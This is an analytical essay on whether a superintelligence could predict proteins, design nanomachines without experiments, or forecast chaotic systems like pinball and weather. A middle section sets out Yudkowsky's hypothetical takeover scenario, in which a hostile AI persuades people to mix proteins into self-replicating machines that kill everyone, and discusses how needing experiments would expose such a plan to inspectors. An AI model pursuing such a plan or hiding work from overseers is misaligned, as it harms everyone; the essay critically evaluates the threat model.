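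This argument, like the explanation of why spin glasses never reach their ground states, assumes that physical processes cannot solve the hard cases efficiently. A protein whose best shape was too hard to find would settle into a different shape or clump with other proteins, and natural selection would tend to eliminate it.

But a process can happen quickly in nature and still take a computer far too long to simulate. At the usual step length for molecular simulations, simulating a protein that folds in one second takes 10¹⁵ steps. A computer running a million steps a second would need about 32 years. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gave a good reason to expect no exponential barrier, but it did not show that anyone would find a fast method.

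Several critics accepted the point about natural proteins but objected that an engineer has to solve the reverse problem. A cell folds a sequence it already has, while an engineer has to find a sequence that will do a particular job. There are 20^100, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and evolution never had to find one for a job chosen in advance.

One participant suggested that folding might, at worst, behave like a secure hash, a cryptographic function whose output changes completely when one character of the input changes. Finding an input that gives a chosen output would then require trying them one by one. Yudkowsky replied, convincingly, that evolution improves proteins by small mutations, which would be impossible if every mutation scrambled the result. This shows that people can improve a protein that already works a little, but it leaves open whether they can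 find one for any job.

Another participant described a laboratory that had altered a gene so that cells built its protein much faster, with exactly the same amino acids. The protein misfolded because one domain had not finished folding before the next emerged. A program given only the amino acid sequence could not have predicted this.

### How AlphaFold 2 avoided the search

Every two years, in an experiment called CASP, researchers try to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, was far more accurate than any earlier system.

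AlphaFold 2 uses two kinds of data besides the protein's own sequence: known structures and related sequences. Its developers trained it on known structures, and laboratories had measured about 170,000 of these over several decades. It can also use the structure of a similar protein as a template. For each new protein, it uses related sequences from other species. Suppose that in these sequences, whenever the 20th amino acid is unusually large, the 75th is unusually small. The two probably touch in the folded protein, where a larger amino acid in one position needs a smaller one in the other to fit. Enough of these clues narrow down the shape even if nobody knows the forces involved.

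The program does not simulate the chain as it folds or try shapes one at a time, so Levinthal's count is no basis for estimating its running time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that the program also does not derive structures from an explicit theory of folding. The NP-hardness proofs are still valid, but they were a poor guide to whether a useful predictor could exist.

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a superintelligence would be able to solve protein folding, and later pointed out that AlphaFold 2 had solved it with much less intelligence. A reader objected that AlphaFold 2 relied on related sequences, which a newly invented protein may not have. Yudkowsky agreed that the full problem remained unsolved, because nobody could enter a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it. Designing nanotechnology out of proteins would require that ability.

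A later critic argued that Yudkowsky had been right about folding for the wrong reason. Natural proteins are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible sequences, with only a few thousand families of folds. Evolution selected them over billions of years, with no limit on computation, so its success does not show that folding is easy in general. On this view, training compressed information about that small subset into AlphaFold's network, which is bound to fail on arbitrary sequences.

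Accurate predictions for natural proteins are weak evidence that a program can predict the shapes of arbitrary ones. But worst-case hardness implies only that the program will fail on some sequences, not that it must fail on non-natural proteins in general. Many arbitrary sequences have no single stable shape to predict, and an engineer would have little use for them.

### Have the models learned physics?

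One way to test this is to change a protein so drastically that its shape should change, and see whether the predicted shape changes too. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, this way on 200 proteins. They chose the most disruptive replacements they could, such as large amino acids that attract water in place of small ones that avoid it. With 40 per cent of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for the average single-chain protein. With 20 per cent replaced, its average confidence score was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction.

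Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold's prediction for the original protein, since nobody had made the mutated ones. Natural relatives can also share a fold when most of their amino acids differ, so some of the predictions that hardly changed may be correct. The team therefore also tested 15 proteins known from experiments to switch between two folds, and mutated the regions responsible. The predictions again hardly changed. *AlphaFold3*, a review of the program's uses, describes a larger test on 92 fold-switching proteins. More than 280,000 predictions included the alternative fold for only seven of them.

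Newer programs also predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, will attach to a protein. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that on standard tests AlphaFold 3 places about 81 per cent of molecules correctly without being given the binding site, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program.

The researchers then disrupted the binding sites. In one test, they replaced every amino acid in the binding site of an enzyme with glycine, the smallest amino acid. The enzyme normally binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The change removed the positive charges that had held the negatively charged ATP in place, but all four programs tested still put it in the same spot. When the researchers filled the site with bulky amino acids instead, some predictions had overlapping atoms. Across a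 set of 285 proteins, AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of its originally correct placements after each kind of change.

Proteins also move, and many drugs work by holding a protein in a particular shape. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examines the movements implied by Boltz-2, a similar program. Boltz-2 gradually turns random noise into a structure, so each run gives one possible shape. Finding a shape that appears once in a million runs would normally take about a million runs. Hasyim's method instead alters part of the noise from an earlier run, pushes the results towards shapes that have rarely appeared, and then corrects the probabilities to account for the push. The shapes it found included physically reasonable movements, but Boltz-2 favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the program has learned some physics but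 has also memorised some of its training data.

These failures matter less for some purposes than for others. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* mentions earlier studies in which searches for new drug-like molecules found similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality, whether researchers used AlphaFold 2's structures or measured ones. Biologists can often rely on these programs for the shape of a natural protein, but they should be much more careful when using them to predict what a mutation does.

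### Designing new proteins

Yudkowsky's critics raised the reverse problem, protein design, and people can already do some of it. In November 2026, *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how OpenAI's general-purpose language models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and proposed shapes for minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target. A specialised program then supplied the amino acid sequences, and other programs helped choose which candidates to make.

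Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 candidates, or 10.9 per cent, bound to their targets in the laboratory. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, and only one was for another. The developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported higher rates, but such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding.

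In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself, for minibinders whose shapes were already known:

| Target or shape | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Three unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |

The same models are bad at predicting how a natural protein folds. Head Topics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reports an average score of 0.26 out of 1 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for OpenAI's best internal model, compared with 0.93 for the specialised program ESMFold2. So design can be easier than prediction, the opposite of what the critics feared. A predictor must find the one right answer for any protein it is given, whereas a designer can choose a simple shape and needs only one of the many sequences that would work. For one of the unpublished shapes, GPT-6.2 produced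 two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from memory. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduced their training data, and Head Topics adds that OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used. In response, OpenAI cites its results on the unpublished shapes and 38 successful designs that shared only 30 to 50 per cent of their sequence with the original protein. This is good evidence against simple copying, although the much lower success rate on unpublished shapes suggests that familiarity helps.

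All 322 candidates in the first experiment had scored well in the software used to select them, but 287 failed. If a device needed ten new proteins, each with an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, all ten would work the first time about once in 4 billion attempts. A designer with a laboratory could find ten that worked by testing about 90 candidates on average. Even at the 85 per cent success rate for MDM2, ten untested designs would all work only about a fifth of the time.

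Better software could reduce the number of tests. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,766 designed binders, in which combining confidence scores with a physics-based score separated the designs that worked from the failures better than confidence scores alone. A superintelligence might find much better ways to choose which designs to test.

Binding is also not enough to make a protein a useful medicine, because it can attach to its target without changing what the target does, and it may not be safe. Far fewer measurements exist for these effects than for protein structures, so a superintelligence would need many more experiments to learn to predict them the way AlphaFold learned to predict shapes.

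## Designing self-replicating nanomachines without trial and error

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario needs new proteins that do far more than stick to a target. In 2022 he presented it as a lower bound on what a hostile superintelligence could do. In it, the AI orders the proteins and persuades someone to mix them. They assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds machines out of stronger materials. Those machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. The AI designs all of this by thinking, so there are no failed prototypes for anyone to notice.

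### Molecular manufacturing

The idea of such machines comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* analysed what they could do. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which tiny arms press reactive molecules together at chosen points and build an object a few atoms at a time. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego, and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand. One of Drexler's designs is a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, about a third as many as in a haemoglobin molecule.

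Yudkowsky and Soares cite biology as proof that self-replicating machines can exist. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes build whatever proteins the cell's genetic instructions specify. An engineer might do better than evolution, which has to reach every design through small changes that each help the organism, and so could hardly produce a mechanical arm that is useless until complete. Proteins also hold their folded shapes mostly through forces far weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond.

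This is good evidence that self-replicating machines can work in water, using soft materials and random collisions, but much weaker evidence that machines can assemble diamond atom by atom, which no organism does. Strong bonds also make assembly difficult, because a tool has to release the atoms it places. titotal compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

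In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began collaborating to build a nanofactory. They simulated a tool that would leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair attached to the surface easily, but when the tool pulled back, detaching the pair from the surface took less energy than detaching it from the tool. In one set of simulations, the better version of the tool failed four times out of five. A later paper used a more detailed simulation and reported that the tool worked every time.

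The collaboration never found out which was right. Its only experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images of the surface. Without better images, nobody could have checked whether a tool had placed any atoms. The team struggled partly because diamond kept ruining the microscope's tip, which then had to be repaired on a different material. The simulations covered the tool and the surface but not the microscope, so they could not have revealed this problem. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped pairs of surface atoms back and forth by pushing them.

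The collaboration had hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030, but its work seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2023 titotal guessed that Drexler's kind would take at least another 60 years at the existing rate of research, if it ever worked. Researchers have made more progress on other kinds of nanotechnology. Chemists have made molecular motors, and biologists can fold DNA into boxes and other shapes, but neither group has made a general-purpose factory.

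### titotal's five steps

titotal divided Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps and guessed whether an AI could complete each one within a few tries, with almost no experiments:

| Step | titotal's guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade people to do the laboratory work | Yes | AI can already pass for a human in short exchanges |
| Design proteins that form a working factory | Unlikely | Predicting how the parts interact is harder than predicting their shapes |
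| Get that factory to build better machines | Not without mistakes | Mistakes at this stage do little harm, so the AI might still succeed |
| Turn those machines into a weapon that works on everyone | Probably not | Bodies and surroundings vary too much |
| Coordinate the machines across the planet | Probably not | Conditions vary too much from place to place |

titotal put the chance that at least one step is uncomputable in practice above 99 per cent, while stressing that the individual judgements were guesses.

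The 99 per cent figure is hard to justify from the table. Three of the steps look doubtful. If they were independent and each had about a 79 per cent chance of being uncomputable, the chance that at least one was uncomputable would be 99 per cent. But they are not independent, because all three depend on how well a superintelligence can predict complicated systems without testing them. If one discovery about simulation made all three possible, and its absence made all three impossible, the chance would be only 79 per cent. The scenario also requires a weapon that kills nearly everyone at the same time, which demands far more reliability than most technological goals do.

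titotal also wrote that if one step is uncomputable, the whole plan is too. This is true only of a plan without experiments. An AI that could not calculate which proteins would form a factory might still find out by making and testing them, and then continue with the rest of the plan. titotal accepts that experiments could rescue some plans, and argues that they would make those plans slower and easier to stop.

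A superintelligence could also choose a different plan. Although each extra step makes a plan less likely to work, having more plans raises the chance that at least one will. If a hundred independent plans each had a 1 per cent chance of success, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Independence is doubtful here too, because many plans for new technology would fail for the same reasons.

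Readers of titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* disagreed about how much it would matter if this particular plan failed. Suppose someone warns that a saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever asked how, says he will blow up the boiler. One reader thought that learning the boiler could not explode would be some evidence that the ship was safe. Another replied that the fear of sabotage and the fear of a boiler explosion rest on different arguments. Both points are reasonable. Yudkowsky has used nanotechnology as the standard example for many years, so its failure would count against his judgement of what is feasible. But *If Anyone Builds It* states that its argument does not depend on nanotechnology, and its own takeover story leaves nanotechnology out.

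### Parts that nobody has tested

Another critic of the scenario argues that a new kind of nanomachine would need years of experiments in first-rate laboratories. An experienced engineer can reasonably expect even a complicated machine like a new circuit board to work the first time, because its chips come with precise specifications that their makers have checked by testing huge numbers of them. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of parts for nanomachines.

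A reader who runs a molecular nanotechnology company agreed, saying that simulations of the reactions needed to build with diamond take days or weeks and still don't match laboratory results. More accurate methods exist, but their computation grows as n⁷, so doubling the size of the system takes 128 times as much work. Chemists routinely use these methods on small molecules, so the reader exaggerated in saying that they can handle nothing bigger than a helium atom. The reader also claimed that the faster n³ and n⁴ methods provably can't be improved, but gave no proof when asked.

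One argument against designing nanomachines without trial and error is the lack of data. AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of protein structures, and no similar collection exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI could invent many fast approximations that all fit the published results but predict different outcomes for a new reaction. Some of the published results are also wrong, and an AI that cannot repeat the experiments may not know which. The Freitas and Merkle simulations are a small example of this problem, since two calculations of the same tool gave opposite answers.

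In reply, someone asked the reader to imagine 10,000 of the smartest scientists thinking for a billion years, with perfect memories and 10³⁰ computer operations but no useful experiments. The questioner estimated that they would have perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing the technology. The reader thought they would have no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

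The comparison is misleading. Nothing the scientists know determines the number of fingers, so the obstacle there is missing information. The known laws of physics do determine how a specified group of atoms is likely to behave, so the main obstacle to predicting it is computation. An experiment avoids that computation because the scientists can observe what the atoms do. They could also check a fast approximation against a slow, accurate one on a few atoms, or against well-established measurements such as how water's temperature rises as it absorbs heat. But a check on ten atoms may not reveal an effect that appears only in ten thousand. Some information would also be missing, such as the impurities in a particular laboratory's chemicals.

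### The precedent of protein folding

Yudkowsky replied that the critics' style of reasoning would have misled them in 2008. People told him then that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, because folding depends on a delicate balance of many weak forces, and a small error in any of them might change the result. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose proteins that fold in especially predictable ways, not that it could predict every natural one. AlphaFold 2, a system far weaker than a superintelligence, later predicted how most natural proteins fold.

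AlphaFold 2 is a strong reply to anyone who is certain that prediction will fail, because it shows that experts can mistake the difficulty of their own methods for the difficulty of the problem. It is weaker evidence that prediction will succeed for nanomachines, because AlphaFold 2 depended on decades of laboratory measurements and mechanosynthesis has no large body of relevant experiments. The precedent suggests that AI can do much more than people expect when such data exist.

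Yudkowsky's point about choosing special cases applies more directly. A designer can use stiff parts whose shapes hardly change, make them large enough that small errors don't matter, and run them slowly. The reader with the nanotechnology company accepted that AI could greatly speed up the design of mechanical parts like these, because much simpler calculations are enough. The reader thought the hard part was making the first ones, because that involves breaking and forming chemical bonds.

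Other defenders of the scenario listed more ways to avoid brute-force simulation. A superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, prove mathematical shortcuts, or invent better approximations. It might also design something that works under every theory it still considers plausible. Engineers did this with an early GPS satellite in 1977. Some people doubted that its clock would run fast by the amount relativity predicts, so the satellite carried a correction that controllers could switch on after launch. A designer with ten separate doubts may need only ten such switches, but if the doubts interact, the design must allow for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

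An AI could also try many designs at once. If each of 30 designs had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one worked. But if all 30 relied on the same mistaken approximation, they could all fail. Making 30 designs to see which works is still an experiment, even if it takes only one round.

### How far simulation reaches

Molecular dynamics programs calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny distance and repeat. In 2017 Juan Perilla and Klaus Schulten published a simulation of the protein shell of HIV and the water around it. It included 64 million atoms and covered 1.2 microseconds of simulated time. Other teams have simulated a billion atoms, but for much shorter times.

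The fastest machine for smaller systems is probably Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built for this purpose. It simulates roughly 100 microseconds a day for a system of about a million atoms. Drexler's replicators would copy themselves in about an hour, and simulating a million atoms for that long on Anton 3 would take around 100,000 years. Each time step depends on the one before it, so adding more computers helps much less than it would with a task that splits into independent parts. These simulations also normally use simplified forces that don't allow bonds to break or form, and those are the events that matter most in mechanosynthesis.

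Biologists can simulate a whole cell if they leave out most of the atoms. They usually simulate JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. In 2023, Jan Stevens and colleagues modeled the entire cell with 561 million beads, which represent more than six billion atoms. The model gave them a detailed starting structure but did not simulate the cell living and dividing.

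Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues at the University of Illinois went further with a less detailed model. It tracks molecules as they move around a three-dimensional grid and react at random, at rates taken mostly from experiments. The simulation covers the full cell cycle of about 105 minutes, including DNA replication and cell division. One run takes several days on two graphics processors, dozens of times longer than the real bacterium takes.

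This model does not help much with one-shot design. Its reaction rates come from decades of laboratory work on this bacterium and its relatives, and biologists still don't know what dozens of the bacterium's genes do. Nobody would have measured the rates for a machine made of entirely new parts, so an AI would have to calculate them with the slower and less certain methods.

Chip designers face a similar problem. They simulate one transistor in detail, summarise its behaviour in a few simple rules, and use those rules to simulate circuits with millions of transistors. A superintelligence could treat nanomachines the same way, so the 100,000 years is not a minimum for designing one. But chip designers check their rules against real transistors before relying on the rules. The critics' claim is therefore strongest for the first few parts and weakens as more parts are tested.

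### How many experiments would be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer claim that a superintelligence could do without experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to and from the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes. That is only two and a half times faster, and no vehicle could make the trip more than three times faster.

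They argue that intelligence can shorten the remaining hour too. A clever researcher may find the answer in old data, think of a quicker test, or run many rough tests in parallel instead of careful ones in sequence. The Human Genome Project finished two years early because its scientists mapped most of the genome in the final two years, after their methods and equipment improved. People also run fewer trials when each one is expensive. Software engineers release programs that half work and fix them later, while the builders of space probes check everything they can before launch.

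These examples make it likely that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do, but they don't show that it would need none. The genome project got faster because people built and tested better machines, and space probes are made largely of parts that engineers have already tested on Earth.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much AI can save in this way, though in AI research, not chemistry. They gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

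At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the researchers used the best human attempt as the standard. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), typically reaching the same score in about 17 hours instead of 40. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but its result barely changed when the researchers scored the humans on only the other seven.

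This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for another year, the figure would reach about 37. The models' final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore reach a good result much more quickly, but their best results have not improved as much.

Suppose a nanotechnology project would take human researchers 1,000 experiments in a row, and the same ratios applied. A system 2.3 times as efficient would need about 435 experiments, and one 37 times as efficient would need 27. Both are large reductions, but a one-shot design allows no experiments at all. The ratios may also be different in a laboratory. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, whereas a chemist may wait weeks for a sample and then be unable to tell why it failed.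 On the other hand, a superintelligence would by definition be far better than Opus 5.5.

When AI speeds up the earlier stages of research, testing can become the slow part. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A superintelligence that could recognize its own bad ideas would have fewer ideas to test.

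Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes studying such questions more carefully by defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it controls, and then estimating how long the work would take. The nanotechnology dispute has mostly produced guesses. One of titotal's readers saw about a 50 per cent chance that a million superintelligences could build some very powerful kind of nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal doubted that the superintelligences could even assemble enough laboratories in a year.

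### What changes if experiments are necessary

The most obvious effect of needing experiments is delay. A one-shot plan might take days or weeks, but a plan with experiments requires premises, equipment, supplies and people or robots to do the work, and each failure means making and testing something new. If that takes years, the AI depends on human-run power stations and chip factories throughout. The critic who compared nanomachines with circuit boards thinks people could use those years to study the AI and correct its goals. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong with it.

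The AI might also make mistakes in its experiments that it cannot reverse. A failed protein in a test tube does little harm, but a machine that behaves unexpectedly outside the laboratory could reveal the whole plan, and the AI cannot practise that stage many times in secret. The later steps in titotal's list are therefore harder to work out by trial and error than the earlier ones.

The third effect is that other people can see the work. titotal suggests watching for suspicious experiments as a safety measure, possibly with the help of other AI systems. It would be difficult to disguise the work as unrelated research, which would not produce the data the AI needs about nanomachines, but the AI might not need a disguise. A company could give an AI a laboratory to develop medicines or new materials and welcome its progress with molecular machines. OpenAI's protein designs went through laboratory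 tests openly. Inspectors would have to recognise a dangerous project among thousands of legitimate ones that used the same equipment.

All three effects would shrink as laboratories became more automated. Robots able to do any experiment a technician can do would save time and leave fewer people to notice anything odd. titotal and the reader who gave the 50 per cent estimate disagreed about whether building such laboratories would take a couple of years or much longer, even with superintelligent help. Another participant thought the dispute had little practical importance, because less powerful AI systems would make humans obsolete before any system could design nanomachines by thought alone.

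## Forecasting pinball and the weather

Unlike predicting what a nanomachine will do, which is mostly a problem of computation, forecasting a chaotic system is mostly a problem of information. In an investigation for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger used pinball to show how quickly a tiny error in measuring the starting state can ruin a forecast.

### Twelve bounces

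Heninger simplified the game to a ball moving without friction on a flat board, among three disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The ball travels in straight lines and bounces off the disks as light bounces off a mirror. The player wants the ball to stay among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance e apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different places, where the directions of the surface differ by an angle of at least e/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2e/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Le/R apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

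After n bounces the error is 5ⁿe. Once it is as large as the radius of a disk, a ball that should hit the centre of the disk might miss it completely. Setting 5ⁿe equal to R gives the horizon:

n = ln(R/e) / ln 5

With a camera accurate to 0.1 millimetres, we can predict about three bounces. If the starting error is the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, we can predict 12. The second measurement is a million times more precise than the first, but it adds only ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or 8.6, bounces.

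Five is a minimum, because the paths are already spreading apart when the balls reach the second disk. With this spreading included, the error grows nearly sevenfold per bounce, even if the ball goes straight back and forth between two disks. At that rate, an atom-sized error becomes as large as a disk after about 10 bounces.

AI Impacts says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids precision finer than the size of an atom. This is wrong because the principle limits the combined precision of position and momentum, so a heavy object can have both a very precise position and a very precise speed. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second between bounces, the smallest possible error in its position is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, roughly ten million times smaller than an atom. Gravitational-wave detectors already detect movements smaller than that. With this error, the formula gives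 about 22 bounces, although heat and air would probably spoil the forecast much sooner in an ordinary room.

Moving the limit from 12 bounces to 22 makes little difference to the argument. In quantum mechanics the ball is a small packet of waves, which widens at each bounce at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. Soon after the forecast horizon, the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the board. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing in the present determines where it will turn up, so a superintelligence could not improve the forecast by finding more information.

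### Where the two-week limit comes from

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across chaos in 1961 when he restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout. The printout gave one number as 0.506, while the computer had stored 0.506127. Within a couple of simulated months, the new run no longer resembled the original.

Making the starting error in pinball five times smaller always lets us predict another bounce, at least until the quantum limit. In 1969 Lorenz argued that measuring ever smaller eddies in the atmosphere would extend forecasts by less and less, because small eddies change faster than large ones and errors in them also grow faster. Suppose errors take two days to spread from weather systems 500 km across to systems 1,000 km across. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of the size shortens this time by 37 per cent, so spreading from 250 to 500 km takes 1.26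 days and from 125 to 250 km takes 0.79 days. The infinite series adds up to only 5.4 days, so an error in even the tiniest eddy would reach the 1,000 km systems within that time.

The two-week figure is slightly older. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. At that rate an error grows only sevenfold in two weeks, so the estimate depended heavily on the size of the starting errors.

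Researchers now usually run a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states and wait until the two runs are no more alike than the weather on two unrelated days. In these experiments, this takes about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Another study found that making today's starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Averaging many forecasts can preserve some skill for around 23 days, because their random errors partly cancel out.

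### Looking for a longer limit

All these estimates rely on simulations of how errors grow. Vonich and Hakim instead asked whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast of the weather that followed. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast.

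For each of 732 starting times in 2020, two per day, the researchers ran a forecast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere. They compared the forecast with what had happened and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted those numbers slightly and repeated the process, first for two days of weather and then for longer periods. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions.

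The adjusted starting states reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent, and all 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting states to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal air-pressure patterns.

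Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the weather that followed. Part of the adjustment was, on average, the same throughout the year. A forecaster could apply that part in advance, but it reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, another neural network, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. The comparison is biased slightly against the adjustments, since Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted data.

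A later study by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes this explanation more likely. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period, which also reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent. In another test they adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. GraphCast's improvement from the starting state alone then fell from 79 per cent to 31 per cent. They now say their 30-day result is uncertain evidence for a longer limit, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting.

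GraphCast may also lack the process thought to cause the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI weather models and found none of the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. The paper attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast-changing features of the atmosphere. The models learn the average effect of these features on large weather systems without simulating them, so errors in the small features never spread.

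Pangu-Weather is a good test because it comes in versions with different time steps. The version that steps 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the one-hour version does so for only 2.0 days, and tiny errors grow much faster in it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that more complete data make the models more realistic but worse at forecasting. The one-hour version also produces unrealistic fine detail, so its forecasts may fail sooner partly because it takes 24 times as many imperfect steps.

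Vonich and Hakim addressed this kind of objection. They compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, which includes small eddies, and argued that a month of agreement makes most sense if those eddies have little influence on large weather systems.

Being able to reproduce past weather doesn't show that it could have been forecast, as pinball illustrates. For any sequence of disks, however long, some starting position sends the ball through exactly that sequence, provided no disk appears twice in a row. Someone who has watched 30 bounces can therefore work out a starting position that reproduces them, even though the game was unpredictable beforehand. That position may differ from the measured one by less than the width of an atom. Adjusting 10.8 million numbers to match past weather could succeed for the same reason. The two-week limit may be wrong for the largest weather patterns,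 but these experiments are weak evidence against it.

### Better hurricane forecasts

AI has improved practical forecasts much more clearly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that used to take about a decade. The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

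The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* reports that the model's forecasts of storm paths 12 to 72 hours ahead were slightly more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones in the 2025 Atlantic season. The gap has since widened. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model's five-day path forecasts that year, as of 6 September, were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the official ones. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

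The DeepMind model's predictions for Hurricane Lowell jumped around from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily in the right direction. A steady forecast is more useful to people deciding whether to evacuate. The model did better with Hurricane Isaias in October. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

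None of this changes the two-week limit. A five-day forecast is well within it, so the errors the model removed were always avoidable. The pinball equivalent is a better camera that lets us predict four bounces instead of three when the horizon is 12. A superintelligence could probably remove many more such errors, and people in a hurricane's path would benefit greatly from a good ten-day forecast instead of a good five-day one.

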